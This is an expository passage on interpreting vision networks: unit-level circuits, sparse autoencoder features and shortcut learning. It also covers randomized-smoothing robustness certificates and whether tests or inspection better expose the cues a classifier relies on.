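The best known early attempt to read a vision network unit by unit is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Some units in an early layer respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Their method can be read from their weights: at every point along the curve, a unit adds evidence from simpler detectors for curves in a similar orientation and subtracts evidence from detectors for the opposite orientation. The researchers then followed this account to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the learned ones. People understand this structured computation, but it is only a small part of a network.

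A later unit detects cars by responding when earlier units detect windows in the upper part of its area and wheels in the lower part. The next layer spreads this signal over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it saves units, since a network can keep the two signals apart as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. It also makes single units hard to interpret. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

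Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for separating such mixtures. An autoencoder is a small extra network that converts one layer's list of numbers x into a much longer list z, then tries to rebuild x from it:

z = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Vz + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ |z_k|

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second pushes most entries of z to zero, so only a few describe any one image patch. Each entry is a candidate feature, which researchers try to name by looking at the patches that activate it most.

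*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied this method to every layer of three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 features. People judged these features easier to interpret than single units, so part of the opacity that Zimmermann and colleagues measured came from studying single units instead of features. One network built its curve detectors from line detectors, much as InceptionV1 does. For a Granny Smith apple, features for green appeared in the early layers, features for round shapes appeared in the middle layers, and a later feature combined the two.

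The same network recognised a freight car from its container and wheels, which are parts of the object, and from graffiti, which is a shortcut. The researchers found a shortcut in each of seven classes and tested the effect of removing it. The network's score for telling real examples apart from pictures that had the shortcut but not the object rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and ordinary accuracy fell by 0.1 points. But they had chosen these classes because earlier work had already reported their shortcuts.

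In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted a dictionary of 32,000 features from DINOv2 and examined which ones mattered when a simple readout used the model's output for different tasks. Tracing objects relied on features for their borders. Estimating depth relied on features for perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine detail, cues that people also use. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found separate features in DINOv2 for a rabbit's ears, body, face and paws.

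These findings look like both heuristics and structured computation. The car detector uses the arrangement of parts, but a caravan or a toy pram could satisfy its rule. Olah and colleagues describe one family of units, which respond where fine detail meets a smooth area, as one of several heuristics for finding an object's boundary. But they also found that the network processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways, which inhibit each other before they merge. A network that merely counted eyes, fur and snouts would not need these pathways. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* guesses that a single answer may involve between a thousand and a million simple heuristics, in which case a person could understand each one and still be unable to follow how they work together.

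The features may also be partly products of the autoencoder. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, caution that features can change from one run of the autoencoder to the next, split into several related features or mix different ones. Fel and colleagues used a version designed to give stable results.

### Right answers from pixels that mean nothing to people

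Carter and colleagues took small photographs from CIFAR-10 and repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss least reduced a network's confidence, until only 5% of the pixels, about 51 of 1,024, were left. A ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of these remnants correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full photographs. Four people classified 19.2% of a sample of such remnants correctly, while guessing would give 10%.

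On ImageNet, a network could identify a pizza from the plate and the table, and a giant panda partly from the bamboo. It could identify some traffic lights from pixels of the sky alone. An adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 also gave confident answers from meaningless remnants of images, so removing one kind of error had not made it rely on evidence that makes sense to people.

A network that can classify an image from a few pixels may still use the others when it has them. Two networks with nearly equal scores can also respond to quite different patterns. Another copy of ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the first copy's remnants correctly.

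Carter and colleagues argue that the remnants contain real patterns in the data, because new networks trained only on remnants reached 95.0% accuracy on remnants of the test images. That figure may be inflated, because the first network's answer guided the masking, and the positions of the surviving pixels could themselves help indicate the class. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels avoid this problem and still scored 51.3%, which is good evidence that scattered pixels carry a lot of information.

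One remedy in the same experiments required no understanding of those patterns. Deleting a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing raised ResNet-18's accuracy on distorted pictures from 75.1% to 80.4% and lowered its accuracy on undistorted ones by only a point.

### A guarantee that works for any network

For small changes to an image, there is something stronger than a test. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to guarantee that an answer will stay the same. The method makes many copies of the image x, adds random noise ε with standard deviation σ to each, and lets the network f vote:

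g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is highest

If the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change smaller than R can alter the smoothed answer g(x), where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

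Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 97.7% of the noisy copies "banana" and the other 2.3% "crocodile". The two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 2 and −2, so

R = 0.25 × (2 + 2) = 1.0

The guarantee works because a small change to the photograph only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates "banana" from "crocodile" and the attacker moves the photograph straight towards it. A change of size d then lowers the probability of "banana" to Φ(2 − d/0.5), which falls to one half only when d reaches 1.0.

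The proof assumes nothing about f, which could be a bag of heuristics or a perfect model of the scene. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the method's "black-box" property. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to systems that answer in text.

A radius of 1.0 allows 100 pixel values to change by 25 brightness steps each, out of 255. If the change is spread evenly over a photograph of the usual size, each value can change by less than one step. The change that got bananas labelled "African crocodile" could alter each value by 1% of its range, for a total size of up to 3.9. Cohen and colleagues could give a correct answer with a guarantee for 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii needed more noise, which reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 57% and then 44%.

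Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples and the guarantee holds only with high probability. *RRISE* (2026) reports that the original procedure needs up to 100,000 noisy copies per image and more than 1,500 GPU hours for 50,000 ImageNet images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a version that is nearly ten times faster and certifies more images.

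The guarantee doesn't cover a rotation, an unfamiliar angle or a scan from another hospital, all of which usually change the pixels by far more than R. It also ensures only that the answer stays the same, whether or not it is right. Grass is still easy to recognise under moderate noise, so a smoothed classifier that relies on it could label a camel in a meadow "cow", and the guarantee would still hold.

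### Whether tests are enough

The case for relying on tests and certificates is that users need correct answers, however the network computes them. Tests can also identify the cues a network uses without examining its internals, as they did with the preference for texture and the pneumonia network's dependence on the hospital. For small changes to an image, a certificate offers more assurance than a test because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of. Cohen and colleagues stress that a failed attack proves little, since stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

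We license drivers in a similar way, by watching them drive. But examiners know from long experience how people fail, and networks fail differently. If a system makes no errors on n random images, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Three million correct answers in a row would support an error rate below one in a million, but only for images from the same source.

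Those who favour inspection argue that a test can expose a shortcut only if its images happen to disturb the cue the system relies on. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied a COVID-19 detector built on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. The detector scored 88.6% overall, but in the more varied of the two collections of scans it wrongly classified 40% of patients without the disease as positive. The researchers traced the similarity between pairs of scans back through the network's layers to the pixels responsible. They found that the network represented scans of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because both had writing on them. A breakdown of the results by collection would also have exposed the problem, but inspection didn't require anyone to know where each scan came from.

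The same method showed that CLIP compared garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the picture. Adding the logo to every truck picture cut accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. Researchers had already found that networks trained on labels used this cue.

A factory example makes a better case for inspection. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a program that detects faulty products by measuring how far a photograph differs from photographs of sound ones. It did well on the standard test, but inspection revealed that part of its score came from very fine detail in the background. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths away such detail, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. An ordinary test would not have shown that improving the pictures would make the detector worse. The program's formula was simple enough for anyone to read,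 so even a transparent rule can depend on a cue nobody has noticed.

Inspection can also raise false alarms. Fel and colleagues found that some of DINOv2's most important features for recognising a rabbit, a fox or a cat were active everywhere except on the animal. A map of this activity would suggest that the model relies on the background, but the features switched off when the researchers removed the animal from the picture, so they depended on the animal. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the usual way to name a feature, looking at the patches where it is most active, may fail in such cases.

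Outside tests have found some previously unknown shortcuts, so inspection is not the only way to find them. But tests and certificates are enough only when people can list the changes that matter in advance, which is seldom possible for a camera in the street. Inspection can suggest additions to the list, and an experiment such as pasting in a logo can then check them. A search that finds nothing suspicious is weaker evidence, because the dictionary of 32,000 features accounts for a little over 88% of the variation in DINOv2's internal numbers, and a shortcut could be in the rest.
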